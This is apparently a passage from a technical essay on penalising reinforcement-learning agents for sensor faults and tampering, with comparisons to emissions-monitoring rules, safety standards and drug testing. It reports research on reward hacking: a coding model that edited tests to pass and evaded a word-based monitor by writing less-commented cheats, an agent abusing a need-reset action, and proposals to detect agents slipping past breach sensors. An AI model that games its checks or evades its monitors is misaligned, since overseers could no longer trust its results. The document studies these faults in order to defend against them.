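Only the product of c and κ appears in the condition, so a designer might save money on sensors and raise the charge instead. Gary Becker argued similarly in 1968 that an authority can catch fewer criminals, fine them more and deter just as many people. Polinsky and Shavell list several reasons to stop short of the maximum fine, including risk aversion and fairness. They also point out that people respond to the perceived chance of punishment.

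That last point matters most for a learner, which knows about the charge only by incurring it. At c = 0.05 and κ = 200, the robot has a 36% chance of getting through its first 20 attempts without a charge, and training strengthens the habit after each uncharged attempt. The charge per attempt averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 44. At c = 0.99 and κ = 10.1, the average is the same but the standard deviation is about 1, so the learner would need roughly 1,900 times as many attempts in the first case to estimate the average equally well. *CSPO* (2026) similarly warns that large coefficients in penalty methods generally can make training noisier and the policy too cautious.

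A ceiling camera that raises c from 0.05 to 0.5 is probably much more worthwhile than increasing κ tenfold, even though the two changes are equivalent in the formula.

### Charges move the agent to other faults

An agent with several faults to choose from picks the one with the highest g − c·κ. The numbers here are invented:

| Fault | Saving g | Detection c | Net saving at κ = 0 | At κ = 20 | At κ = 200 |
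|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose connector | 10 | 0.99 | 10 | −9.8 | −188 |
| Pallet in the way | 9 | 0.05 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| Dust on the lens | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With no charge, the robot chooses the loose connector. At a charge of 20 it switches to the pallet, and at 200 to the dust. These increases reduce the hidden cost from 10 to 4, but coverage under selection falls from 99% to 5% and then to zero. No charge can remove the remaining 4; only a test that detects the dust can.

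Tax authorities have had the same problem. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that had reported less revenue than was implied by other records, such as their customers' purchases. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, found that most firms ignored the notices. Those that corrected their revenue also raised their reported costs, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so they owed hardly any more tax. The most common place for the new costs was "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to check. Some of these costs may have been real, but the notices were about past years, so the firms could change only what they reported.

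In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model that could pass its tests either by fixing its program or by cheating, for example by editing the tests. The prompts told it to pass by any means necessary. A pass earned a reward of 1, and the penalty was a fixed amount multiplied by a monitor's suspicion score from 0 to 1. Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions cheated. With the fixed amount set at 0.5, the share was still 81%. It fell to 30% at 1 and to 1–5% at 2 and 10.

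This is roughly what the condition predicts. A detected cheat that earns 1 and loses 0.5 is still better than an honest failure, which earns 0. At a penalty of 1, the two are about equal, and the cheating disappeared with more training.

Those results used a monitor that reads the model's internal states. Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler detector that looks at the words in the code, with a penalty of 10, ten times the reward for passing. It worked at first, but by step 240 the model was writing cheats with few comments, the detector scored 339 of 344 of them below 0.5, and cheating was back to 46% of passing solutions. Cheating returned because training had lowered c, not because the penalty was too small. The monitor of internal states did not degrade in this way, although the longest runs lasted only 360 steps.

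### Dropouts and disagreements

For a dropout, the worst-case rule for missing readings is enough to remove the saving, because c is 1.

However, the robot is charged 1 per blind step whether or not anyone is near, so while it is blind it has no reason to keep away from people. Polinsky and Shavell discuss this problem as one of *marginal deterrence*: if kidnapping already carries the maximum sentence, the law gives a kidnapper no further reason to spare the victim. One remedy is to charge 1 for each blind step spent standing still and 2 for each spent driving. Neither charge is below the true cost, so the budget still limits the total true cost.

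When two sensors disagree, the software can record the higher of the costs they imply. If the proximity sensor implies a cost of 0 and a camera implies 1, the software records 1. If either sensor is right, the recorded cost is never below the true cost. The worst-case cost that Xu and colleagues use works the same way, but it covers every reading within a fixed distance instead of just two.

Recording the worse reading restores the true cost but adds no penalty for trying to hide it. Suppose a pallet hides ten unsafe steps from the proximity sensor, and the camera detects nine of them. The recorded cost is 9, so the robot still saves 1. To remove that saving, the designer has to charge 10/9 (about 1.11) instead of 1 for each step where the sensors disagree about whether someone is near. If the pallet also blocks the camera, the sensors agree and the charge is zero.

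### Failed self-tests

The charge for a failed self-test is harder to set because the failure puts every reading since the last pass in doubt. If the robot tests its sensor every 50 steps and a test fails, the fault may have begun anywhere from 1 to 49 steps ago. One option is to *back-charge*, replacing the recorded cost of every step in doubt with the maximum. If the recorded costs were all 0, this adds 50, twice the budget for a whole episode. The alternative is a single fixed charge for the failure.

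With a test that detects the fault 99% of the time, the robot's average saving is:

| Unsafe steps hidden | With a back-charge of 50 | With a single charge of 10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −49.5 | −10 |
| 10 | −39.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 40 |

The single charge is right for a fault that hides ten steps. Because it doesn't grow with the number of steps hidden, a robot that has already caused a fault does best to hide as much as it can before the next test. Back-charging removes almost all of the gain in the worst case, but it is far too harsh when the fault hid little or nothing, as with many accidental faults. It also depends on a good test, because at c = 0.5 the expected back-charge is only 25 and the robot gains by hiding more than 25 unsafe steps.

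The robot's average cost is 20 per episode and its budget is 25, so it has room for one back-charge of 50 every ten episodes. Ten episodes contain 200 self-tests, so a failure rate of one in 200 would use up all of that room. With single charges of 10.1, the robot would have room for about one failure every two episodes.

The charge also arrives late. If the learner discounts later costs by 1% per step, a charge 50 steps away counts for only about 60% of its value. The single charge of 10.1 would then have to be 16.7 to deter a fault that began just after the last test. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes a similar correction when it works out how large a penalty C has to be for unsafe actions never to pay:

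C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

Rewards lie between r_min and r_max, γ is the discount factor, and H is the most steps an agent can take to reach an unsafe state once it can no longer avoid one. The agent then stays there and loses C at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 50, C has to exceed only about 0.65. In *ROSARL* (2023), the agent estimates the penalty it needs as it learns, so nobody has to calculate it beforehand. But both methods apply the penalty whenever the agent reaches an unsafe state, so both in effect assume that c is 1.

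Training software can avoid the delay by adding the charge to the 50 stored steps before it updates the policy. It can't do this if the robot has already learned from those steps.

If the robot can request self-tests, back-charging also gives it a reason to request them often, because frequent tests leave fewer readings in doubt when one fails. Polinsky and Shavell describe a similar benefit from lower fines for offenders who report themselves, since an oil spill reported early may be easier to contain. Some unpredictable tests would still be needed, so that the robot couldn't fit a short fault between tests.

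### An experiment on the price of tampering

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) measured what happens as an agent's penalty for tampering increases. The agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. It also has three simulated needs that grow over time (to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors), and it earns a small reward whenever it relieves them. This extra reward totals at most 0.75 per episode. To let the agent tamper, Metoyer added an action that resets all three needs to zero, so the agent can earn the reward without seeing new views, picking things up or opening doors.

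Without the reset action, the agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs. With it, they learned the task in 2 of 80. Metoyer then subtracted a price for each use of the action, in one of the settings where every run had succeeded without it:

| Price per use | Runs that learned the task | Runs that averaged at least one use per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
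| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Metoyer also calculated the best possible policy for a smaller version of the grid. That policy stops using the reset action once the charge exceeds about 0.011, and it reaches the goal at every charge, including zero. The agents that failed earned about 0.7 per episode, while the best policies that Metoyer checked earned at least 1.46, so the failed agents weren't maximising their reward. In most settings their actions were close to random rather than concentrated on the button. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that random behaviour collects most of the 0.75 through occasional resets, which leaves the agent little to learn from except rare accidental successes.

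A charge that satisfies c·κ ≥ g makes tampering unprofitable for a perfect optimiser, but a real learner may need a larger one. In the small grid, when tampering carries no charge, it improves the best policy's score by only 0.012, yet it ruined almost every training run. With a charge of 0.1, about nine times the calculated threshold, all 20 runs learned the task, but seven still tampered. The factor of nine is not a rule, because Metoyer tried nothing between 0.01 and 0.1, and the calculation left out one of the three needs, so the true threshold in training may be higher than 0.011. Metoyer had predicted that a charge of 0.1 would fail, which suggests that these effects are hard to forecast even for someone who has studied the system closely.

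The experiment used one learning algorithm and two small tasks, and Metoyer varied the charge in only one of them. It concerns reward, so applying its results to safety cost is an inference. Metoyer charged the agent for every use of the reset action, so c was 1. Real instrument faults would usually be harder to charge for.

Few experiments treat tampering as a safety cost. Osei's did so for covering dirt, but it too relied on perfect detection. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) instead filters out individual learning updates. This avoids having to set a charge, but the filter must still recognise which updates to reject. One of the paper's tests simulates a running robot's faulty motion sensor, which adds a large bonus to the reward when the robot hits the ground hard enough at speed.

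### A penalty around the sensor

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) proposes a penalty for approaching an instrument, instead of waiting for a fault. In Holtman's example, a highly capable agent runs a car factory and earns reward for each car that a sensor counts. The agent could earn more by feeding false counts into the computer that calculates its reward. Holtman would put that computer in its own building with 5 metres of empty space around it, and install *breach sensors* that trigger a penalty when anything enters the space. A similar zone would protect the sensor that counts the cars.

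Holtman sets the size of the penalty by first limiting what the agent can gain from tampering. The reward for cars stops rising at twice the expected production rate, and the penalty is just large enough to cancel the most the agent could collect under that cap. In the notation used here, the cap puts an upper limit on g, so a finite κ can cover it. Frequent self-tests similarly limit what the warehouse robot can gain from a fault. Without them, a lasting fault could hide up to 1,000 unsafe steps in an episode, while a reliable test every 50 steps limits this to about 50.

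Holtman warns against making the penalty enormous. A sufficiently capable agent would then stop making cars and devote all its resources to guarding the computer against earthquakes and intruders, which could endanger people who never intended to go near it.

The breach sensors are instruments too, and an agent that can fool them has c = 0. For this case, Holtman suggests a second, *sacrificial* zone inside the factory, with the same kind of sensors around a simple button. The agent gets a high reward for pressing the button without setting off the sensors, and pressing it also shuts the agent down. If the agent finds a way past the sensors, it gets more reward by pressing the button first, which reveals the weakness and stops the agent before it reaches the computer.

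This cleverly gets round the problem that no charge deters an undetected fault, by rewarding the agent for revealing one. However, the reward also gives the agent a reason to look for ways past the sensors, which it might not otherwise do, and a trick that works at the real zone but not at the button would stay hidden. The agent also has to predict the consequences correctly, and a simple learner might enter the real zone by accident before it found the button. Holtman acknowledges that an agent could stage fake scenes in front of the car sensor without entering the zone, much as the warehouse robot does with a pallet. The paper reports no experiments on these zones.

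### Fixed prices and budgets

Metoyer, Osei, and Jiang and colleagues all used fixed penalties. Under a fixed penalty, the agent tampers whenever the gain exceeds the penalty, and nothing limits how often. The right penalty also varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed weights on safety cost from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated tasks. The largest weight that kept the agent's reward above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in one task and 30 in two others.

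With a cost budget, the training algorithm adjusts λ, the penalty per unit of cost, to keep the total cost within the budget. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), λ can oscillate, and the policy exceeds the budget if λ reacts too slowly.

A budget can allow some tampering. The warehouse robot's average cost is 5 below its limit, so λ falls towards zero and the robot incurs almost no penalty for five blind steps per episode. It gains little from using them in an empty aisle and most from using them at a busy crossing, where it would have to wait if it could see the people.

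If the charge for each blind step is 1, the average number of unsafe steps still can't exceed 25. But a charge of 1 covers everything from passing slightly too close to hitting someone, and a robot that can't see a person can't brake for them. Five blind steps at the crossing could easily be more dangerous than five visible steps at 90 centimetres, although the total charge is the same.

The robot can also concentrate its blind steps in a few episodes, since the budget limits only the average. Such uneven costs are common in practice. On a simulated driving task in *Saute RL* (2022), a learner that constrains average cost had a mean cost of 16.75 per episode during training, but its 90th percentile was 53. The paper's own method, which lets the agent observe its remaining budget, had a mean cost of 0.22 and a 99th percentile of 0, and earned only about 3% less reward.

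Researchers who study constrained learning add up violations in two ways. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) defines the *soft* violation as a running total in which cautious episodes offset dangerous ones. It notes that this total can be zero while the *hard* violation, which allows no offsetting, keeps growing. If the robot's cost alternates between 0 and 50 from one episode to the next, against a budget of 25, its soft violation after 100 episodes is zero and its hard violation is 1,250.

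A designer can give instrument charges a separate, smaller budget with its own multiplier, so that the robot can't use its unused allowance for close passes to disable its sensors. That budget has to be above zero. Sensors also fail by accident, so no policy could meet a limit of zero, and the multiplier would keep rising throughout training.

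## How do existing rules treat missing readings and failed instruments?

US power plants have had to pay for missing readings since the 1990s. Under the Acid Rain Program, a coal plant continuously measures the sulphur dioxide in its chimney, and each year it must hold one allowance for every ton it emits. Plants can buy and sell allowances, so every recorded ton costs money. If the monitor gives no valid reading for an hour, the plant must record a substitute value, and federal regulations specify how high that value must be.

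### Filling the gaps

eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, from the US government's online edition of its regulations, sets out the formula. It depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's *availability*, which is the share of the plant's last 8,760 operating hours (a year of continuous running) with valid readings.

If availability is at least 95%, the plant fills a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the hour before and the hour after. For a longer gap, it must use at least the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, the level that only a tenth of them exceeded. If availability is between 90% and 95%, the plant can use the average only for gaps of up to 8 hours, and longer gaps need at least the 95th percentile. Between 80% and 90%, it uses the highest reading from those 720 hours for every gap. Below 80%, it uses the maximum potential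 concentration, an estimate of the highest concentration its fuel could produce.

Suppose a plant reads 400 parts per million (ppm) before a gap and 440 after it. Over the last 720 valid hours, its 90th percentile was 520, its 95th was 560 and its highest reading was 700. Its maximum potential concentration is 2,000. These numbers are invented, and they give the following substitutes:

| Availability | 6-hour gap | 12-hour gap | 30-hour gap |
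|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 420 | 420 | 520 |
| 90% to 95% | 420 | 560 | 560 |
| 80% to 90% | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Below 80% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

At the same gas flow, a missing hour in the bottom row uses up nearly five times as many allowances as an hour of a short gap in the top row. Once a gap exceeds 24 hours, the higher substitute applies to the whole gap. In the top bracket, a 24-hour gap adds 24 × 420 = 10,080 to the plant's running total, while a 25-hour gap adds 25 × 520 = 13,000, so the extra hour adds about seven times as much as each of the first 24 would have in the shorter gap.

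When monitor availability is high, short gaps are filled with a mild substitute value, so a plant could under-report its emissions by timing the gaps. If it burned dirtier coal for 20 hours while its monitor was down, the true concentration might be 800, but the record would show 420 as long as the hours at either end were clean. An availability of 95% allows 438 missing hours a year, enough for 18 gaps of 24 hours. If the plant burned dirtier coal during all of them, its recorded emissions for the year would be about 4% too low. This figure is calculated from the formula and isn't evidence that any plant does this.

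The same formula would be far too lenient for the warehouse robot. With 95% availability, the robot could go without readings for 50 of its 1,000 steps. If each gap was short and began and ended in an empty aisle, the software would record a cost of 0 for all 50 steps, even though 50 is twice the robot's cost budget.

The worst value is sometimes a low one. A low oxygen reading makes the calculated emissions higher, so the plant has to substitute a low percentile or the minimum. For moisture, the worst value can be high or low, depending on which equation the plant uses. According to the Federal Register (1999), the EPA knew of two generating units that needed both high and low moisture values at once, and it told such units to apply for their own procedure. A designer who writes a worst-case rule for a robot's sensor has to work out whether a high or low value is worse for every calculation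 that uses the reading.

The EPA first proposed to treat availability below 80% as a violation in itself. One commenter supported this, and another wanted the agency to consider events beyond a plant's control. Several others suggested the maximum substitute instead, and the EPA agreed, expecting it to give plants a strong incentive to keep monitors running. The substitute also has the advantage that nobody has to find out why a monitor was down, which is hard to establish for a single gap.

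### Proving that the controls worked

Many plants have a *scrubber*, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. A gap in these plants' sulphur dioxide record is more worrying because the scrubber might have been off. Section 75.34, in eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, therefore lets them use the ordinary substitutes only for hours when their operating records show that the scrubber was working properly. For any other missing hour, they must enter the maximum potential concentration, even if the monitor's availability is 99%, unless they use a reading from a certified monitor at the scrubber's inlet.

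A plant with good records also gets relief in the lower brackets. Suppose its chimney monitor normally reads 100 ppm. Over the last 720 valid hours, the highest reading was 160 ppm while the scrubber worked and 900 ppm while it was off. The expected maximum with the scrubber on is 180 ppm.

| Availability | Records show the scrubber working | No such records |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more, short gap | 100 | 2,000 |
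| 80% to 90% | 160 | 2,000 |
| Below 80% | 200 | 2,000 |

Without the relief, a plant with good records would have to use 900 in the middle row and 2,000 in the bottom row. The plant has to use either 1.25 times the 160 or the expected maximum, whichever is higher, and here the higher figure is 1.25 times the 160, or 200.

This closes most of the loophole for a plant that could save money by switching off its scrubber during a gap, but it relies on records the plant keeps itself. An equivalent rule for the warehouse robot could waive the penalty for a blind step if a ceiling camera showed that the aisle was empty. The camera footage would be better evidence than the plant's records, as long as the robot couldn't affect the camera.

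### Failed tests and low readings

Plants regularly compare their monitors with a separate reference method, taking at least nine pairs of simultaneous measurements. According to *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, 2006), a plant whose monitor reads consistently low must apply a correction factor to the emissions it reports. The test checks only for low readings, so a plant whose monitor reads high can't correct its reported emissions downward. If the monitor is very accurate, the plant makes the comparison once a year instead of twice.

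EPA's *Acid Rain Program* (1998) reports that 27% of 1,023 sulphur dioxide monitors failed the test for low readings when plants first certified them. The failures had little to do with how much sulphur dioxide was in the gas. They don't mean that plants chose the faults, but a correction that only raises readings removes the benefit of a low reading whether or not they did.

A more serious failure invalidates the data, and the plant has to use substitute data. Schakenbach and colleagues, who worked at the EPA, mention that outside testing firms sometimes carry out a test wrongly and tell the plant only weeks later. If the monitor is then found to have failed, the plant bears the cost of substitute data because of a mistake it didn't make or know about. The back-charge for the robot's failed self-test is similar, and unfair in the same way.

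### Did plants keep their monitors running?

Sulphur dioxide monitors had an average availability of 94.7% in 1994, 96.7% in 1995 and 97.2% in 1996, according to the EPA. *Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data* (1997) gives a median of 98% across all types of monitor in mid-1996. The EPA (2021) found that the median sulphur dioxide monitor had reached 99.8% by the end of 2020. It also found that plants substituted values for 0.9% of their sulphur dioxide hours between 2015 and 2019, and used the harshest kinds of substitute for at most 0.2%.

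Regulators mostly ignore gaps in data from outdoor air monitors, which some agencies seem to switch off on bad days. Zou, who found dirtier air on unmonitored days, contrasted this with the power-plant rule on a Resources podcast, saying the rule creates a very strong incentive against strategic gaps. Zou described the rule as filling gaps with a recent maximum, but that substitute applies only when availability is between 80% and 90%, and most plants face a less strict one.

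The evidence that the rule caused the high availability is suggestive at best. There is no group of similar plants without the rule to compare them with. The largest yearly rise, of two percentage points, came in 1995, when emissions began to count against allowances, but technicians were also still learning to run new equipment. Allowance prices also weaken the incentive explanation. The highest spot bid at the EPA's 2004 auction was $300 per allowance, but plants still kept their monitors running in the late 2010s, when allowances sold at auction for less than a dollar. Some financial incentive remained because other trading programmes use the same readings, but habit and better equipment probably explain part of the record.

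High availability also doesn't show that the remaining gaps are unrelated to emissions. In a year of continuous running, 0.9% is 79 hours, and those could be the hours with the highest emissions. Somebody would have to check whether the gaps coincide with high emissions, as Mu and colleagues did for outdoor monitors.

The thresholds now look lax. In 1998 the EPA decided against raising them because it thought the technology might not be capable of much higher availability. A plant with the median availability in 2020 could miss another 420 hours of readings a year and still be in the mildest bracket.

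### Stopping when a test finds a fault

Safety engineers usually respond to a failed instrument by stopping the machine. Under Part 2 of IEC 61508, if a test finds a dangerous fault in a system with redundant parts, the system can either go to a safe state or isolate the faulty part and keep running safely during the repair. If the repair takes longer than the engineers assumed in their reliability calculation, the system has to go to a safe state. A system that is in frequent use and has no redundancy can't keep running during the repair.

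The warehouse robot has only one proximity sensor, so it would have to stop when that sensor drops out. A stopped robot can't drive past anyone unseen, so it gains nothing from the dropout, and there is no need to calculate a penalty to deter it. Stopping also protects people during the fault, whereas a penalty only affects what the robot learns from it. Neither stopping nor a penalty helps with a pallet that no test detects.

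ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from the German electrical manufacturers' association, warns that unwanted stops tempt people to tamper with protective equipment. It proposes "degraded operation" for systems with two channels. If one channel develops a fault that the designers have classed as tolerable, the machine may run on the other for a limited time, for example to finish the part it is working on. No standard described degraded operation at the time. ZVEI generally rules out running a single-channel system with a known fault.

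ZVEI also points out that existing systems tolerate undetected faults. In two of the more demanding categories of ISO's machinery standard, the system has to detect a fault only by the next time someone needs the safety function. A fault can therefore remain undetected for a month if nobody steps in front of the machine during that time.

### What vote does a broken sensor get?

Many plants use three sensors and shut down if any two signal a shutdown. Engineers call this *two-out-of-three* voting. If one sensor is known to be bad, the designer has to decide what its vote should be.

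If the bad sensor counts as a vote to stop, either of the other two can stop the plant alone. The arrangement has become *one-out-of-two*. If it counts as a vote to continue, both of the others must agree before the plant stops, which is *two-out-of-two*. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, from a safety engineering consultancy, has example figures for all three arrangements:

| Bad sensor's vote | Resulting arrangement | Chance of failing to stop when needed | False stops, relative to three good sensors |
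|---|---|---|---|
| No bad sensor | Two-out-of-three | 0.43% | 1 |
| Stop | One-out-of-two | 0.14% | About 1,000 |
| Continue | Two-out-of-two | 6.6% | About 1/3 |

Counting the bad sensor as a vote to continue makes a failure to stop about 15 times as likely. Counting it as a vote to stop makes the plant safer than it was with three good sensors, but makes false stops about a thousand times as frequent. These figures are for systems that always run this way, so replacing the sensor within a day would leave much less extra risk. They also don't account for an agent that chooses which sensors fail.

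Suppose a robot with three sensors gains from not stopping. While all three work, it needs false "nobody near" readings from two of them to continue. If a dropout counts as a vote to continue, the robot needs only one dropout and one false reading, and a dropout is often easier to cause. If a dropout counts as a vote to stop, causing one makes the robot's task harder, because it must then fool both remaining sensors. Under this second rule, as under the worst-case rule for missing costs, a known gap never helps the agent.

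The designer has this choice only for faults that a test has detected. A sensor stuck on "nobody near" votes to continue until someone detects the fault.

### A turbine that stopped and an intrusion that came to light

Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* is an engineer's account of a gas turbine generator shutdown that two-out-of-three voting among its three safety controllers should have prevented. Over about ten minutes, one controller fell behind in its calculations and lost synchronisation with the other two, and then its communication with the input and output modules timed out. It disabled its own outputs, which forced every safety channel to its safe value and stopped the turbine. The log recorded fire, gas and emergency-button signals at the same moment, although there was no emergency.

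The engineer concludes that the system worked as its designers intended. Two-out-of-three voting can tolerate a failed controller only while the controllers stay synchronised, and once the system couldn't verify that, it shut down, because the design puts safety ahead of production. That describes the design fairly, but the standard didn't require a shutdown, since it also allows a redundant system to isolate the faulty part and keep running. By Kenexis' definition this was a spurious trip, because no condition in the plant required one. The case shows the risk of relying on the voting table alone, since the fault affected the voting mechanism itself and one failed controller out of three was enough to stop the plant.

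In 2017, a shutdown of this kind exposed an attack. Intruders had installed malware, now known as Triton, on the safety controllers of an industrial plant. FireEye, the security company that investigated, reported that December that a check between redundant processors had failed, so the controllers had shut the process down. The owner then investigated and found the intrusion. FireEye thought the intruders had probably caused the shutdown by accident.

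In an indictment unsealed in 2022, the US Department of Justice confirmed the outline, described the plant as a foreign refinery, and said the malware caused two automatic emergency shutdowns. According to Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to the incident, engineers mistook the first shutdown for an ordinary fault, and the intrusion was discovered only after the second, about two months later.

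Triton is the best evidence here for a strict response to failed checks. The check was meant mainly to catch accidental mismatches, but it caught a deliberate change. If the controllers had logged the failure and carried on, the intruders might have stayed much longer. However, the check caught the intruders because they made a mistake, so the case is weak evidence of how such checks would do against a more careful attacker. The first shutdown kept the plant safe but didn't lead anyone to the cause.

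### Missed drug tests

Sports authorities have the same problem with athletes who can't be found for a test. Under the 2021 World Anti-Doping Code, top athletes in a testing pool have to name a place and a 60-minute slot for every day, so officials can test them without warning. Three missed tests or failures to file this information within 12 months count as a doping violation, even if the athlete has never tested positive. A tribunal can cut the usual two-year ban to one year if the athlete was less at fault.

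Refusing or evading a test even once is a violation. The standard ban is four years, the same as for a positive test for many of the most serious substances. The Code applies something like the worst-case rule to a deliberate gap and a milder rule to a gap that could be an accident.

The threshold of three missed tests protects careless but honest athletes quite well. Suppose officials try to test an athlete six times a year, and the athlete accidentally misses each test with a probability of 5%. The chance of at least one miss is 26%, but the chance of three or more is only about 0.2%. However, an athlete who is doping can miss two tests in any 12 months without a ban, and if those are the two that would have been positive, the doping goes undetected. The power-plant rule's allowance for short gaps has the same weakness, because anyone who can choose when to miss a test or reading can exploit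 an allowance meant for accidents.

### Who bears the charge?

A charge changes behaviour only if it falls on somebody who can do something about the fault:

| Case | Who bears the charge | Can they influence the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Power-plant monitor | The owner, in extra allowances | Yes, through maintenance and backup monitors |
| Gas turbine controller | The owner, in lost production | Partly, through maintenance |
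| Triton | The owner, in lost production | Only by keeping intruders out |
| Missed drug test | The athlete, in a ban | Mostly |
| Warehouse robot's dropout | The robot, in safety cost | Only for faults that depend on how it drives |

The power-plant rule fits this condition best. The owner chooses the equipment, employs the technicians and buys the allowances. The owner can also avoid the charge honestly, because the rule doesn't require substitute data for any hour in which a certified backup monitor gives a valid reading. The owner is therefore usually in the best position to prevent a gap, so the EPA can ignore the reason for it without being too unfair.

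Shutdowns are less well targeted, because the company loses the production while the staff who could fix or bypass a bad sensor are under pressure to restart the machine. In the Triton case, the intruders caused the fault and bore none of the lost production, though they eventually lost their access because of the shutdown. A stop can still be the right response there, since its main purpose is to protect people, not to deter anyone.

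The warehouse robot falls between the owner and the athlete. It can choose a route that doesn't shake the connector loose, so a charge for that dropout could change what it does. Only the robot's owner can replace an ageing part or install a backup sensor, so a charge for worn-out parts would have to reach the robot's owner to have any effect.

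## What harm can charging for instrument faults do?

Suppose the warehouse robot's sensor drops out by accident on 1% of steps. Charging 1 per blind step adds 10 to the recorded cost of each 1,000-step episode, which is 40% of the budget of 25. The robot used to spend about 20 steps per episode too close to people. Its recorded cost is now about 30, which is over budget, so it has to cut those close steps to about 15, although it did nothing to cause the dropouts.

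### Accidental dropouts and the budget

If each close step earns 3 units of reward, giving up five of them loses 15 units per episode. People get more distance in return, but the amount of caution depends on the condition of a sensor. A designer who wanted that much caution could have set a budget of 15 instead.

The loss may be larger than this estimate. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) warns that constrained learners tend to get stuck in overcautious policies, which meet the constraint but earn little reward. Its remedy is to adjust the budget during training. Accidental charges that use up 40% of the budget probably make the problem worse.

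Charges for instrument faults also make the training signal noisier. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that depend partly on things the agent can't influence, such as customer demand on a mobile phone network. They prove that if the uncontrollable part of the reward is added to the rest, a policy that is best for the rest is also best for the total, because the uncontrollable part has the same expected sum whatever the agent does.

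At a fixed λ, accidental charges therefore wouldn't change the robot's best policy. They change it here because the budget is fixed at 25. The charges use up 10 of that, so λ rises until the robot's close steps fit into the remaining 15.

Charging for dropouts slows learning even at a fixed λ. In the analysis by Dietterich and colleagues, the number of trials needed to guarantee a good estimate of a policy's value is proportional to the variance of its total reward. Suppose the robot's own cost has a variance of 100 between episodes. Independent one-step dropouts with a mean charge of 10 per episode add about 10 to this variance, so the robot needs about 10% more episodes. If the sensor instead drops out for 50 steps at a time, once every five episodes on average, the mean charge is still 10 but the added variance is about 500. The robot then needs about six times as many episodes as it would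 without dropouts.

If the sensor gets worse and drops out on 3% of steps, the charges alone come to 30 per episode. No policy can then meet a budget of 25, because the robot incurs the charge for each blind step even when it stands still. The multiplier λ therefore keeps rising. If it rises by 0.01 per episode for each unit of excess cost, it reaches at least 50 after 1,000 episodes. Once λ reaches 50, the robot passes up a step worth 3 units of reward if the step has more than a 6% chance of a cost of 1, so it makes few deliveries and still exceeds its budget.

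### Raising the budget to 35

The obvious fix is to raise the budget by ten, the expected number of dropouts. If the robot can't avoid any of them, this restores the original allowance of 25 for close steps.

But suppose a loose connector causes the dropouts, and the robot can prevent six of the ten by driving slowly over a ramp. Its charges for dropouts fall to 4, leaving 31 for close steps. If a technician then tightens the connector and the dropouts stop, the robot can use all 35 for close steps, so the repair would make the robot more dangerous.

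The higher budget also weakens the guarantee. With a budget of 25 and a truthful sensor, the robot's true average couldn't exceed 25 unsafe steps. With 35, it could have 25 unsafe steps in view and another 10 while blind.

Leaving the budget for close steps at 25 and giving blind steps their own budget works better. The blind-step budget should be slightly above the accidental average of 10, or chance alone will often push its multiplier up. Engineers should also measure that average in a way the robot can't influence, such as by putting the same sensors on carts that people push along fixed routes. If they used the robot's own record, a robot that caused more dropouts would get a larger budget.

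### False alarms in fighter aircraft

A self-test can also report a fault that doesn't exist. Military aircraft show how often this can happen. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, published these preliminary figures for the F-35 fighter's diagnostic system as of February 2017:

| Measure | Required | Block 2B software | Newer Block 3F software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight hours between false alarms | 50 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
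| Flight hours between false alarms critical to flight safety | 450 | 878 | 430 |
| False alarms per valid maintenance event | None set | 14 | 33 |
| Share of detectable failures correctly detected | 98% | 90% | 96% |

At these false-alarm rates, if a designer charged for every alarm, well over 90% of the charges would be for faults that didn't exist. But in 2,634 flight hours, only three of the older software's roughly 3,700 false alarms were critical to flight safety. A designer could therefore keep most of the deterrent and avoid most of the false charges by charging only for alarms from tests with a good record.

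The F-35 was still in development, and the figures for the newer software come from only 430 flight hours. A later DOT&E report noted a patch that helped filter out the false alarms, according to The National Interest's *Why the F-35 Isn't Ready for War*.

Some F-35 faults also set off several alarms at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar problem when it scored reactors on how long their safety systems were unavailable. Its staff noted that the failure of a support system could count again against the systems that depended on it, and they developed a new index partly for this reason. If one power supply feeds both the warehouse robot's proximity sensor and its camera, the software should charge for a failure of that supply as one fault, not two.

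False alarms can hide real faults too. DOT&E's *F-15 Eagle Passive Active Warning and Survivability System (EPAWSS)*, a 2022 assessment of another fighter's self-protection equipment, found a "very high incidence" of failure indications from its built-in test. It warned that crews might lose confidence in the equipment or miss a real failure. In 2024, DOT&E found that the built-in test had improved but still gave false alarms on operational test flights.

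### Limits on needless shutdowns

In process plants, a false alarm can shut down production. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of needless shutdowns, or *spurious trips*, for each safety function. Neither standard has a formula for that rate, so Ye (2020) derives one in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*.

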